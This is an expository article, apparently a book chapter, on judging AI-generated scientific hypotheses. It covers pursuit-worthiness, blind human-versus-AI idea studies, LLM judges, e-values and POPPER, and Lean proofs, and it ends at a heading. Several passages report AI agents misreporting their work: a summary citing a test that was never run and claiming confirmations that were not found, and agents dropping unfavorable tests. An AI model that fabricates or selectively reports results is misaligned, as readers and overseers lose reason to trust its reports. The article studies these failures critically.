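Suppose the bicycle company is deciding whether to run a proper test of the rain hypothesis, and measures both the value of each outcome and the work needed to reach it in weeks of an analyst's time. Accepting the hypothesis would be worth 10 weeks, because the company could service more bicycles on the day after rain. Rejecting it would be worth 3, because planners could stop allowing for it, and an inconclusive result would be worth nothing. Acceptance would take 4 weeks of work, because it would require data from more cities, while rejection would take 2 and an inconclusive study 3.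 The company estimates the probabilities as 0.2 for acceptance, 0.5 for rejection and 0.3 for an inconclusive result.

The expected value is 10 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.3, or 3.5. The expected cost is 4 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.3, or 2.7. The difference is 0.8, so the test is worth running even though the company thinks the test is more likely to reject the hypothesis than accept it. Nearly half of the expected value comes from the chance of ruling the hypothesis out.

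A positive score isn't enough if the analyst has time for only one test and the hypothesis about school holidays scores 1.5. The ranking can also change without anyone learning anything new about the ideas. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues imagine a hundred ideas that all take the same resources to pursue, one of which is more valuable than the rest. If a new method greatly reduces the resources needed for the other 99, it may be better to pursue some of those instead. They think AlphaFold had a similar effect in structural biology by predicting in seconds what can take weeks or months to establish by experiment.

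Subtracting cost from value only makes sense if both are in the same units, and few laboratories could say how many weeks of work a piece of knowledge is worth. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues offer the formula as a way to organise such judgements, not to describe how scientists make them.

The simple version also treats every acceptance as equally valuable, whether or not the idea is true, although a note mentions that the model could take truth into account. This matters for a system that accepts its own hypotheses too readily. If a quarter of the company's acceptances would be mistakes, and each mistake would waste 10 weeks of work, the expected value falls from 3.5 to 2.5, which is too low to justify the test.

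### Illusions of pursuit-worthiness

The company may get its probabilities from the system that proposed the idea. Suppose the story about commuters was so convincing that everyone put the chance of acceptance at 0.2, when the true probabilities were 0.05 for acceptance, 0.65 for rejection and 0.3 for no verdict. The expected value is then 2.45 and the expected cost 2.4, for a net gain of 0.05. The test is barely worth running, and almost any rival idea would be a better use of the analyst's time.

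Curtis-Trudel and colleagues call this an "illusion of pursuitworthiness". The company would probably run a sound test and correctly reject the hypothesis, so it might never form a false belief about rain, but it would have lost the chance to test something better. The mistake would also be hard to notice, because even with the original probabilities the company expected not to accept the hypothesis four times out of five. Only a long run of the system's ideas could reveal that its estimates were too high.

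They call an inflated probability of this kind spurious plausibility. A system can also exaggerate the value of an idea, for example by suggesting that it will open up a new line of research, which they call illusory fertility. If accepting the rain hypothesis were worth 6 instead of 10, the original score of 0.8 would fall to zero.

They also warn of efficiency traps, in which scientists pursue poor ideas because testing them is quick and easy. Lower costs do make an idea more worth pursuing. Halving all the costs, for example, would raise the score of the unlikely version of the rain hypothesis from 0.05 to 1.25. But scientists can overlook some costs, such as the time colleagues spend checking the results. Other costs come later. Structural biologists have called for more work on how proteins fold, and Curtis-Trudel and colleagues think that relying on easily obtained predictions could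 leave the field without theories it will need.

### Letting systems set the agenda

The formula assesses ideas for one group of scientists at a time. In *Automating Pursuitworthiness* (2026), Khosrowi considers what might happen if whole fields took their ideas from AI. Khosrowi distinguishes systems that carry out tasks towards a goal people have chosen, such as AlphaFold, from systems that predict discoveries or recommend what to study, such as Google's co-scientist. The paper raises four concerns about the second kind.

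One difficulty is performativity, where a prediction changes the thing it predicts. If a system forecasts that a topic will become important and a funder responds by supporting work on it, the forecast may come true whether or not the topic deserved the money. Developers usually test these systems on past papers, which the forecasts could not have influenced. Once scientists start following the recommendations, a high success rate could reflect the system's ability to identify promising topics or just its influence on what scientists study. An experiment in which only some laboratories receive recommendations might help separate the two. Khosrowi also wants experiments and simulations, but notes that they would still need a standard for which of the resulting projects were worth doing.

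Nobody can measure pursuit-worthiness directly, so developers train their systems to predict something else, such as citations or whether two concepts will appear together in a future paper. But a topic can attract papers because well-connected institutions work on it or because money is available, which doesn't mean that more people should study it. Gu and Krenn had more than 100 research group leaders rate 4,400 ideas from their system SciMuse, and then trained models to predict how interesting such experts would find an idea. About a quarter of the ideas scored 4 or 5 out of 5. Developers could state exactly what their systems predict and test how the recommendations change when the prediction target changes, which would be easier than finding out what a grant committee rewards.

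Khosrowi also worries that the systems will recombine familiar ideas, and that a few popular systems will push a whole field in the same direction. Tang and Yang's finding that AI ideas stay close to their starting papers gives this some support. But Sourati and Evans have built a system that deliberately looks for hypotheses that human scientists are unlikely to think of. Conservatism therefore seems to be at least partly a design choice, although an idea isn't worth pursuing merely because nobody would have thought of it.

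The last concern is that whether a truth is worth finding depends on people's values, such as which diseases they most want to cure. The rain hypothesis would help the company's profits, while its customers might prefer a study of injuries. People can address this by setting the goals and leaving the system to search for ways to reach them. Khosrowi objects that goals often change during research, that a system's training may contain values nobody can see, and that researchers rushing to publish may not stop to reflect. These are good reasons for people to revisit the goals during a project, which the co-scientist allows, but they don't show that this division of labour is impossible.

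Someone could answer all four concerns by saying that human-led science already has these problems, since funders follow fashions and committees can be conservative. Khosrowi replies that automation spreads the same bias much more widely, but also grants that a machine's faults are often easier to correct than a person's. Together, these points support testing such systems before whole fields depend on them, but not keeping them out of agenda-setting altogether, which Khosrowi doesn't ask for.

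### Ideas before and after the experiments

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) was the first large blind comparison of human and AI research ideas. Si, Yang and Hashimoto paid 49 researchers in natural language processing to write one proposal each, on topics such as reducing bias or factual errors in language models. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a matching proposal on the same topic for each one. The agent generated 4,000 short ideas per topic, removed near-duplicates, which left about 5%, and ranked the remaining ideas through pairwise comparisons. A language model rewrote all the proposals in the same style, and 79 researchers reviewed them without knowing which were which.

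The reviewers rated the AI ideas as significantly more novel than the human ones and slightly less feasible. For a while this was the best evidence that language models could match experts at proposing research, although Gupta and Pruthi's plagiarism findings later cast doubt on how novel some of the ideas were. Ranking the AI ideas was also subjective. When one of the researchers chose 49 proposals by hand, only 17 were among the agent's own top choices.

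In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then had researchers carry out 43 of the proposals, 19 written by humans and 24 by AI. The researchers chose their topics but were randomly assigned proposals within them, and didn't know whether a human or an AI had written them. They could change details such as the dataset but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours on each project and wrote a short paper, and 58 experts reviewed the papers and code blind. The table gives the average scores out of 10 before and after the researchers carried out the ideas.

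| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before they were carried out, and lower afterward. The study's firmest result is that the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more. The final gap is less certain. When each of the 181 reviews counts separately, the human projects are significantly better on every main measure except novelty. But four or five reviews of the same project are not independent evidence about AI ideas in general, and when each project counts only once, none of the final differences is significant. It is therefore safer to conclude that the AI ideas lost their apparent advantage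 than to cite the study, as Curtis-Trudel and colleagues do, as evidence that AI ideas prove less fruitful than experts' ideas even when experts carry them out.

Poor execution probably doesn't explain the drop. People spent somewhat less time on the AI ideas, 94 hours compared with 113, but reviewers rated the two groups almost equally on code quality and on how closely they followed the proposal. A likelier reason is that the reviewers had different things to judge. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, a 2026 paper that breaks published studies down into their reasoning steps, quotes the team's explanation that reviewers of an untested idea often speculate about results that reviewers of a finished project can see.

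Scores before and after the work were only weakly correlated in most cases. Among the AI ideas, the more exciting reviewers found a proposal, the less exciting the finished project tended to seem. The ideas came from a 2024 model and all concerned ways of prompting language models, so the scores are weak evidence about what current systems propose. The difficulty of judging ideas from proposals is more likely to persist, because it concerns human reviewers. This is a reason to run small trials, such as ScientistTwo's runs on part of the data, rather than read proposals more carefully.

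### What scientists think of AI hypotheses

A much larger survey, *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), covers fields where such trials are expensive. The team collected 121,640 recent preprints, mostly in biology and medicine, with some in chemistry and the social sciences. A language model extracted each paper's puzzle, background and human hypotheses. In one of the team's examples, the puzzle is why borrowers repay more reliably when a whole group is responsible for each member's loan, and the human hypothesis is that members watch and put pressure on one another. The team gave 26 language models only the puzzle and background, and asked them to propose hypotheses.

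Each participating scientist received five AI-generated hypotheses about their own paper, chosen to differ from one another, and rated them from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to adopt them. Of the 112,101 scientists invited, 6,749 (about 6%) participated, and 5,259 of these supplied the 25,139 complete sets of ratings. Participants resembled the other invitees in age, publications, citations and earlier use of AI. Their attitudes toward AI may still have differed, but the team could not check this for people who never replied.

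The scientists preferred hypotheses that resembled their own. They rated similar ideas as less novel but more feasible and more probable, and were more willing to adopt them even after the analysis controlled for those ratings. A 0.1 increase in cosine similarity to the scientist's own hypothesis was associated with about the same increase in willingness as one more point for novelty. This preference may be partly reasonable, because the scientists had already done the research and knew which of their hypotheses had held up. But that knowledge should mostly affect their probability ratings, so the remaining preference looks more like attachment to their own approach.

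Probability also mattered more than the other qualities. Each extra point for probability was associated with a 0.31-point rise in willingness to adopt a hypothesis, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. Bao and colleagues interpret this as risk aversion, which was strongest in biology and medicine, where failed experiments are costly. Under the pursuit-worthiness formula, an improbable idea can be worth testing, so scientists who favor probable ideas may pass over some worthwhile risks. However, willingness to adopt a hypothesis could mean wanting to test it or being inclined to believe it, and probability should matter more for belief.

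Medical scientists were the most willing to adopt AI ideas and social scientists the least. Most of the difference came from senior social scientists. Across fields, senior researchers rated the ideas' quality about the same as junior researchers did but were less willing to use them. Social scientists also gave the AI ideas the lowest ratings for novelty, feasibility and probability. The team suggests that language models do worst where a field has competing interpretations and no consensus to reproduce.

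### Missing null hypotheses

A null hypothesis states that there is no effect, difference or relationship, for example that rain does not affect the next day's hires. Scientists seldom propose null hypotheses, and every model in the survey proposed them even less often, including two research agents that could search the web. Bao and colleagues think the training data is the cause, because journals publish far more positive findings than null ones and failed projects often leave no public record.

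Testing the positive hypothesis can produce the same knowledge, because the company would learn that rain doesn't matter by rejecting the claim that it does. The shortage of null hypotheses is therefore most harmful where everyone assumes an effect and nobody would think to test it, because a system that rarely proposes them is unlikely to suggest checking the assumption.

Hypotheses from the 19 models that answered without a reasoning stage were very similar to one another, while those from reasoning models were more varied. The team could not establish whether reasoning models' hypotheses were more or less varied than people's. The survey's models, which include o3 and DeepSeek R1, are much less capable than those of late 2026.

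The team looked for wider effects in 38.9 million papers in medicine and the social sciences. The share of abstracts with no null claims had been falling, but rose after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The timing fits the idea that AI discourages null findings, but other changes in publishing could have contributed. The team also ran a simulation in which losing null results greatly reduced what a field learned. The simulation assumes that AI use suppresses null results, so it illustrates the possible damage but is not evidence that the suppression is happening.

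### How well LLM judges agree with experts

Bao and colleagues also used the ratings to test LLM judges, giving Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research the same instructions and scale as the scientists. The correlation (r) between a judge's scores and the scientists' did not exceed 0.35 on any quality, and an r of 0.35 accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the scientists' ratings. The judges scored nearly everything a little above the middle of the scale, and encouraging them to use extreme scores made little difference.

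LLM judges did better when the team showed them two hypotheses and asked which was better. They agreed with the scientist's preference 53% to 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But rewording the question without changing its meaning could change their answer. This instability matters for systems that rank ideas by Elo tournament, because they rely on thousands of such comparisons.

The team then trained its own judge from Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open language model. The judge is a reward model, meaning that it gives each text a score, and it learned from pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated differently. As in the Elo system, the gap between two hypotheses' scores gives each one's predicted chance of winning, but here the winner is the one the scientist rated higher. Training adjusts the scores to fit these preferences, with a larger gap where the ratings were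 further apart.

On unseen pairs, the biology version matched scientists' judgments 69% of the time on novelty, 62% on feasibility and 67% on probability. The social science version scored 64%, 62% and 67%. For comparison, in reviews of 26,731 conference submissions, a second reviewer shared the first reviewer's preference between two papers 61% of the time.

Bao and colleagues conclude that their reward models exceed this 61% level of human agreement and that existing automated judges don't, but the comparison is less clear. The 61% measures agreement between different people on finished papers, mostly at computing conferences, while the reward model predicted how one scientist would rank ideas about their own work. In chemistry, which had little training data, neither the specialised nor the general model reached 61% on feasibility. The best existing judge also matched the 61% on novelty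 and probability when it compared ideas directly. The figures do show that training can teach a fairly small model something about experts' tastes that larger models miss without it.

A reward model trained on these ratings could learn which ideas the scientists like without learning which ones will work. It would also learn their preference for ideas like their own, and the execution study found that expert opinion predicted results poorly. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* lists training judges on experimental outcomes instead as an open problem. That would need many completed projects, including failures, and each project in the execution study took over 100 hours.

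### Whether experts agree with themselves

Experts don't always give the same idea the same rating twice. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers at Duke University rate six AI ideas and one human idea taken from a recent paper in their field. Typically about three weeks later, the researchers rated a new set of AI ideas and the same human idea, which they hadn't been told they would see again.

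The reliability of the overall rating was 0.586, where 1 would mean that everyone repeated their first score exactly. For a single researcher, a change of less than about 4.4 points on the ten-point scale could be ordinary inconsistency. A laboratory that prefers an idea one expert rated 7 to another the same expert rated 5 may therefore be acting on noise. Averaging several experts' ratings would help, unless they all make the same mistake.

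The evidence that the researchers rated inconsistently is better than the evidence for the title's claim that their standards drifted in a particular direction. The average rating of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points, but the rise was not statistically significant, and the researchers gave about the same weight to originality, clarity and other qualities both times.

Zhang and colleagues also tuned an LLM judge to the first round of ratings and used it to choose the AI ideas for the second. The new selection scored 0.29 points higher than the old one, but the score of the unchanged human idea rose by more than that. After adjusting for this rise, the team found no improvement. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest gain, and on average nearly half of the AI ideas appeared in both rounds. Repeating an idea across rounds is still an easy precaution, because without it the team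 would have had no reason to doubt the gain.

### Scoring the written case for a study

One response to inconsistent judgements is to give reviewers a more detailed form. Ghose and Hyun, in *Toward computational assessment of scientific justification across biomedical research lifecycles* (2026), present SciJust.AI, a prototype in which people or a language model score research documents against 67 criteria. The criteria cover seven stages, from the first concept to public communication, and seven components, such as rigour, feasibility and ethics. Each stage is worth 100 points. At the concept stage, rigour and innovation count for 24 points each, while at the funding stage, feasibility and the use of resources count for 40. Ghose and Hyun call these weights preliminary and say institutions would need to test and adjust them.

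Such a rubric could help a committee notice that a proposal never explains why the study is feasible. But it scores the written argument, and language models are good at writing arguments. If the bicycle system estimated a one-in-five chance of accepting the rain hypothesis, a reviewer could use the rubric to check that the system gave reasons. To judge whether one in twenty would have been more accurate, the reviewer would need to know how often earlier ideas had held up when the system gave them a one-in-five chance.

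## What statistical tests and formal proofs can guarantee

A formal justification for an idea is a guarantee that holds whenever its stated assumptions hold, regardless of who or what proposed the idea, whereas how convincing a written argument is depends on the reader. A statistical test can guarantee that a false hypothesis will pass at most, say, 5% of the time, and a machine-checked proof can guarantee that a theorem follows from the axioms of mathematics. Neither guarantee requires anyone to understand the base model that generated the idea. But someone has to make sure that the assumptions hold, and an AI agent can easily violate those of a statistical test.

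### Null hypotheses and e-values

A false positive occurs when a test rejects a true null hypothesis, for example by finding that rain affects the next day's hires when it doesn't. The false-positive rate is the probability of this happening. Researchers set a limit α on this rate, commonly 0.05, before they see the data.

Most tests produce a p-value, which is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Rejecting the null hypothesis when p is 0.05 or less limits the false-positive rate to 5%, but only for a single test planned in advance. If there is no real effect, an agent that runs up to five independent tests and stops at the first p-value of 0.05 or less will still report an effect about 23% of the time. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) identifies this increase in false positives as the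 main obstacle to using p-values when earlier results determine the next step.

E-values avoid this problem. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence against a null hypothesis, and its expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares it to the money held by a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the bets are fair at best, so the gambler doesn't get richer on average. A gambler who turns $1 into $20 has therefore either been very lucky or bet against a false hypothesis.

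It is easy to work out how lucky. Suppose the null hypothesis is true and the e-value reaches 20 with probability q. Those cases alone contribute at least 20q to the expected value, and the other cases can't subtract anything because an e-value is never negative. The expected value is at most 1, so 20q is at most 1, and q is at most 0.05. The same argument works for any α:

P(E ≥ 1/α) ≤ α

Rejecting the null hypothesis only when the e-value E is at least 1/α therefore keeps the false-positive rate to α.

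E-values from successive tests can also be multiplied, just as a gambler can stake all the money from one bet on the next. If each e-value has an expected value of at most 1 given the earlier results, the product also has an expected value of at most 1. The agent can therefore choose each test based on the previous results and stop at any point.

### How POPPER tests a hypothesis

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to hypotheses written in ordinary language, such as "Gene ZAP70 regulates the production of Interleukin-2". Its system, POPPER, is named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that scientists should try to refute their theories. POPPER instead tries to refute the null hypothesis, so a hypothesis passes when the evidence against its null is strong enough.

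A design agent receives the hypothesis, the results of earlier tests and a description of the available datasets, but not the data. It proposes a narrower claim that the data could test, then criticises and revises its proposal. Another language model, the relevance checker, rates the test's relevance to the main hypothesis from 0.1 to 1. In the published runs, tests that scored 0.8 went ahead, but those that scored 0.6 didn't. An execution agent then writes and runs the code, fixes any errors and reports a p-value.

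POPPER converts each p-value into an e-value with the formula

e = κ × p^(κ − 1)

where κ is a number between 0 and 1 that researchers must fix in advance. Huang and colleagues leave κ open in their general description, but the totals in their published runs match κ = 1/2, which gives

e = 1 / (2√p)

This is a valid e-value because, if the null hypothesis is true, an exact p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the average of 1/(2√p) over that range is

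∫₀¹ 1/(2√p) dp = √1 − √0 = 1

POPPER multiplies the e-values and declares the hypothesis validated if the product reaches 1/α. Otherwise it designs another test, up to a fixed number of tests. The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol also has a threshold for supporting a hypothesis, but the agent chooses the number that is compared with it.

Suppose the agent in the bicycle project tests the rain hypothesis in one new city at a time. With α set to 0.05, the product has to reach 20.

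| City | p-value | e-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.04 | 2.50 | 2.5 |
| Second | 0.01 | 5.00 | 12.5 |
| Third | 0.10 | 1.58 | 19.8 |
| Fourth | 0.20 | 1.12 | 22.1 |

After three cities the product is just short of 20, so the agent tests a fourth, gets a p-value of 0.2, and rejects the null hypothesis. Relying on such a weak result is less suspicious than it may seem, because the fourth test could also have counted against the agent's hypothesis. Any p-value above 0.25 gives an e-value below 1, and a p-value of 0.8 would have reduced the product to 11.0.

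In exchange for the freedom to continue, the agent needs stronger evidence. To reach 20 in a single test, it would need a p-value of 1/1,600 or less, whereas a conventional test planned in advance needs only 0.05.

### How well POPPER controlled errors

Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on two collections of hypotheses. The first, DiscoveryBench, supplied 86 findings from published research in six fields, including sociology and economics. The second consisted of claims that a gene regulates interleukin-2 or interferon-gamma, two proteins that immune cells use as signals, and came with 22 tables containing about 85 million records. To measure false positives, the team shuffled columns of the data to destroy any real relationships. The limit α was 0.1, and the base model was Claude Sonnet 3.5 unless the table shows otherwise.

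| False-positive rate | DiscoveryBench | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| Without the relevance checker | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% |
| Fisher's method instead of e-values | 31.1% | 26.4% | 17.3% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 as base model | 23.0% | 78.0% | no result |

POPPER stayed at or close to the limit while validating between 58% and 64% of the true hypotheses. An ordinary coding agent validated 38% of the true hypotheses from DiscoveryBench and at most 2% of those about genes. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, assumes that the tests are independent and doesn't allow for stopping early.

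The most instructive result came when Claude Haiku 3.5, a weaker model, ran the tests and validated 78% of the false hypotheses about interleukin-2. The theorem and the formula were the same as before and still mathematically valid, but the assumptions behind the guarantee no longer held, and a reader could not have detected this from the e-value alone.

The team also gave 18 of the interleukin-2 tasks to nine biologists and bioinformaticians, two tasks each. POPPER was 9.7 times faster, and its error rates were not significantly different from theirs. With so few tasks, though, the comparison could have missed even a fairly large difference.

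### Whether the tests bear on the hypothesis

Huang and colleagues' first assumption is that if the main null hypothesis is true, the null hypothesis of every narrower test is also true. Suppose the main null hypothesis is that rain has no effect on the next day's bicycle hires, and the agent tests whether buses are fuller on a dry day after rain. Buses might be fuller because people postpone shopping trips when it rains, even if bicycle hires are unaffected. The agent would then correctly reject the null hypothesis about buses but wrongly count this as evidence that rain affects bicycle hires.

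POPPER made a similar mistake with the gene RAB39A. The agent planned to test whether genetic variants near RAB39A affected immune traits related to interleukin-2, but the code tested whether the variants affected the activity of RAB39A itself. They did, with a p-value of 2.8 × 10⁻¹³, which converts to an e-value of about 940,000. The combined e-value was about a million, well above the required 10, so POPPER validated a false hypothesis.

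A correct verdict can also rest on a poor test. POPPER rightly concluded that the gene LCP2 regulates interleukin-2, with a total of 22.7. Nearly all of the evidence came from a test showing that LCP2 is more active in immune tissues, and without that test the total would have been about 0.4. But a gene could be active in those tissues for many other reasons, and the design agent had rejected the same kind of test on those grounds in the RAB39A run.

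The LCP2 run's written summary was worse than its verdict, because it reported a strong correlation from a test the agent never carried out and said physical interactions had been confirmed when the agent had found none. The guarantee limits how often POPPER validates false hypotheses, but it does not cover the reasons POPPER writes afterward.

Even a relevant test may not establish the proposed explanation. Fewer hires after rain would count against the null hypothesis, but the cause could be colder weather rather than commuters' habits. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) argues that agents make it easy to produce plausible positive results, and that empirical claims need experiments designed to challenge them. For the rain hypothesis, that could mean comparing dry days that follow rain with dry days of the same temperature that don't.

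### Whether each p-value is valid

The second assumption is that each e-value is valid given the earlier results, which requires, among other things, a statistical test that suits the data. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 425 tasks in which an agent has to choose a test, run it and report a p-value. In one example, the agent had to test whether the number of mutations in a tumour is related to the share of cancer cells in the sample. GPT-5.4 detected a few extreme values but still fitted a straight line, and those values produced a highly significant result. A rank-based test, which extreme values affect much less, showed no significant relationship. The agent's code ran correctly, so checking for software errors would not have revealed the problem.

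The agent also needs fresh data, or at least data that didn't influence its choice of test. In POPPER's run on the gene GRAP2, the four p-values were 0.031, 0.183, 0.028 and 0.056, and their e-values multiply to 20.9, more than twice the required 10. But all four tests used the same table of gene activity in different tissues, and three of them examined versions of the same correlation between GRAP2 and interleukin-2. Multiplying the e-values in effect counted some of the same evidence more than once. If that correlation had arisen by chance, it would probably have lowered all three p-values.

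The hypothesis about GRAP2 was correct, but the run provides much less evidence for it than 20.9 suggests. The first test alone gives an e-value of 2.8. In the bicycle project, the equivalent mistake would be to analyse the same city four times with slightly different forecasting models and multiply the results.

Huang and colleagues also assume that the agents' training was independent of the data. Hiding the data from the design agent doesn't help if the base model was trained on a published analysis of them.

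### Whether the agent reports every test

The product has to include every test the agent ran. Suppose the agent in the bicycle project gets a p-value of 0.8 in the fourth city, blames the city's records and tries a fifth, where the p-value is 0.2. If it leaves out the fourth city, it will report a product of 22.1 and reject the null hypothesis. The correct product is 12.4, which is too low to reject it.

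POPPER lets the execution agent try again after a failure. Retrying is harmless if the code crashed before producing a result, but not if the agent discarded an unfavorable result. In the LCP2 run, POPPER assigned a conservative p-value of 1 to the test it never performed, which halved the total evidence. Huang and colleagues found no sign of such manipulation in 128 failed runs, but a language model did most of the classifying and people checked only 30 of its labels. A reader can rule out missing tests only with a run record that the agent can't edit.

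Scientists traditionally guard against selective reporting by preregistering a study, that is, publishing the plan before collecting the data. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that this doesn't work when the study consists of running an already available language model, because a researcher can try many analyses and then register the one that worked. An agent with access to the bicycle company's three years of data could do the same.

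Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, propose a correction for agents that choose an analysis after seeing its results, as they often do when asked for a compelling finding. The method takes advantage of the fact that researchers can reset an agent, which they can't do with a colleague. They rerun it on many subsamples of the data and record how often it chooses the same analysis. They then calculate how much more often it does so when the p-value is at least as favourable as the one it originally reported. If this ratio is λ and the null hypothesis is true, Bayes' rule gives

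P(p ≤ t | chosen) = P(chosen | p ≤ t) × P(p ≤ t) / P(chosen) = λt

where t is the reported p-value. For example, if an agent reports 0.03 and is twice as likely to choose the analysis when the p-value is that low, the corrected p-value is 0.06.

In simulations, the correction brought the false-positive rate close to 5%. It doesn't need any account of the agent's reasoning, which is an advantage because stated rationales are unreliable. But the guarantee holds only for large samples, and only if the agent selects consistently and reports its analysis accurately. The method also can't correct for a person who sees the results and rewrites the prompt, because researchers can't rerun that person's decisions.

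### Testing many hypotheses

The share of validated hypotheses that are true depends partly on how many of the tested hypotheses were true, so a 10% limit on false positives does not mean that 90% of validated hypotheses are true. If only one in twenty tested hypotheses were true, almost three-quarters of those POPPER validated at its interleukin-2 error rates would be false. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that if every hypothesis were false, every validated one would be too.

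The false discovery rate, the average share of accepted hypotheses that are false, is a more useful measure for a system that produces many hypotheses. Madras and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, control this rate when searching for patterns in the behaviour of AI models, such as how often an image generator draws orange cats. They found that existing methods based on language models had false discovery rates of 40% to 95%.

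Their starting point is an existing procedure called eBH, which ranks K hypotheses from the largest e-value to the smallest. It finds the largest k for which the kth e-value is at least

K / (kα)

and accepts the top k hypotheses. With ten hypotheses and α set to 0.1, a single accepted hypothesis needs an e-value of at least 100, but if five pass together, each needs only 20. Adding this step to the existing methods brought their false discovery rates down to around the 10% target. It also reduced the number of true discoveries by 36% on average.

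The new method, DISCO, recovers some of these losses. Standard eBH needs the number of hypotheses in advance, so a researcher who allows for 100 and tests 40 must meet a needlessly high threshold. DISCO uses the number actually tested. To keep the guarantee, it restricts what the search can learn from the results. The agent sees only a rough range for each e-value, and must stop testing a hypothesis once its e-value passes a preset level or the hypothesis has been tested a preset number of times.

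Madras and colleagues can get fresh data by sending the AI model another prompt. Many scientists lack this advantage. For example, a biologist who wants fresh data about GRAP2 may have to run another experiment.

### Machine-checked proofs

A mathematical proof can give a stronger guarantee than a statistical test because it leaves no room for a false positive by chance, but it is difficult to make sure that a proof contains no mistakes. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how mathematicians have traditionally checked their work repeatedly, only to find small errors that invalidate the whole argument. Languages such as Lean, introduced in 2013, let them write proofs that a computer checks step by step.

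The most striking example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Anthropic's Claude and released on November 20, 2026. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. It states that all the function's zeros, except those at the negative even integers, have real part 1/2. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean.

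In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the following day. They confirmed that the formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves that exact statement, and that independent programs accept the proof. For two of those programs there is also a formal proof, which takes set theory as given, that neither will ever pass an incorrect argument. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) also established that the result depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the code did not assume what it was supposed to prove.

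No one could read 17 million lines closely enough to assess them, so the proof is opaque. But readers don't have to follow it, because they can rely on the checking programs, which perform one narrow task and which other people can inspect and run. As with the theorem about knots, it doesn't matter how the argument arose. Failed attempts don't weaken a proof that works either, although many unreported statistical tests could make a significant result worthless.

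The checking programs can't check whether the formal statement is the one people meant. Suppose someone mistakenly formalized the Riemann hypothesis only for inputs with a real part greater than 1. The zeta function is never zero there, so the statement would be true and fairly easy to prove, and Lean would accept the proof. The same problem occurs in POPPER's irrelevant tests, where the agent correctly answers the wrong question.

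For the Riemann hypothesis, this risk was small. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described the formal statement more than a year before the proof, and experts had examined it carefully. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's code proved that statement. When an AI scientist system writes both a new theorem and its proof, no one has checked the formal statement beforehand. People would need to read the statement and its definitions, though these are usually much shorter than the proof.

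A checked proof also doesn't guarantee that anyone understands why the theorem is true. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) presents a successful check of the Lean code and an unfinished guide for human readers. Two days after the proof appeared, the guide was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen statements that it did not prove. The Lean proof has no such gaps, so mathematicians knew that the theorem was true before they could explain the argument to one another.

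### Whether the question was worth asking

Neither a statistical test nor a formal proof shows that a research question was well chosen. The Riemann hypothesis mattered because mathematicians had spent more than a century connecting it to other problems. The proof checker Lean would also accept a valid proof that an arbitrary fifty-digit number is divisible by seven, even though that result has no such connections.

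An e-value measures the strength of the evidence against a null hypothesis, not the size or importance of an effect. With enough data, the bicycle company could get an e-value of a million for a fall of one hire in ten thousand. The fall would almost certainly be real, but too small to justify changing a maintenance schedule.

A limit on false positives makes the rain hypothesis safer to pursue. But how much the company values accepting the hypothesis depends on its plans and customers, so no statistical test or proof of the hypothesis could have determined that value.

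## Whether the systems respond to evidence

A valid statistical test is no help if the agent ignores the result. Suppose that, whatever the data showed, the agent in the bicycle project would have reported that rain reduces the next day's hires. The report might be true, but the agent's work would give readers no reason to believe it.

The argument at issue is that the process behind a result justifies it only if the process would have gone differently had the evidence been different. Bayes' rule shows why this matters. A reader who learns of the agent's report should multiply the odds of a rain effect by

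P(agent reports an effect | there is one) / P(agent reports an effect | there is none)

If an agent reports an effect 95% of the time whether or not there is one, the ratio is 1 and its report doesn't change the odds that the effect is real. If it reports an effect 95% of the time when there is one and 19% of the time when there is none, the ratio is 5 and its report multiplies the odds by 5. An agent that ignores its data can still have a good record on questions whose answers it learned in training, so a reliabilist would need to see its record on new questions.

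### What the agents wrote as they worked

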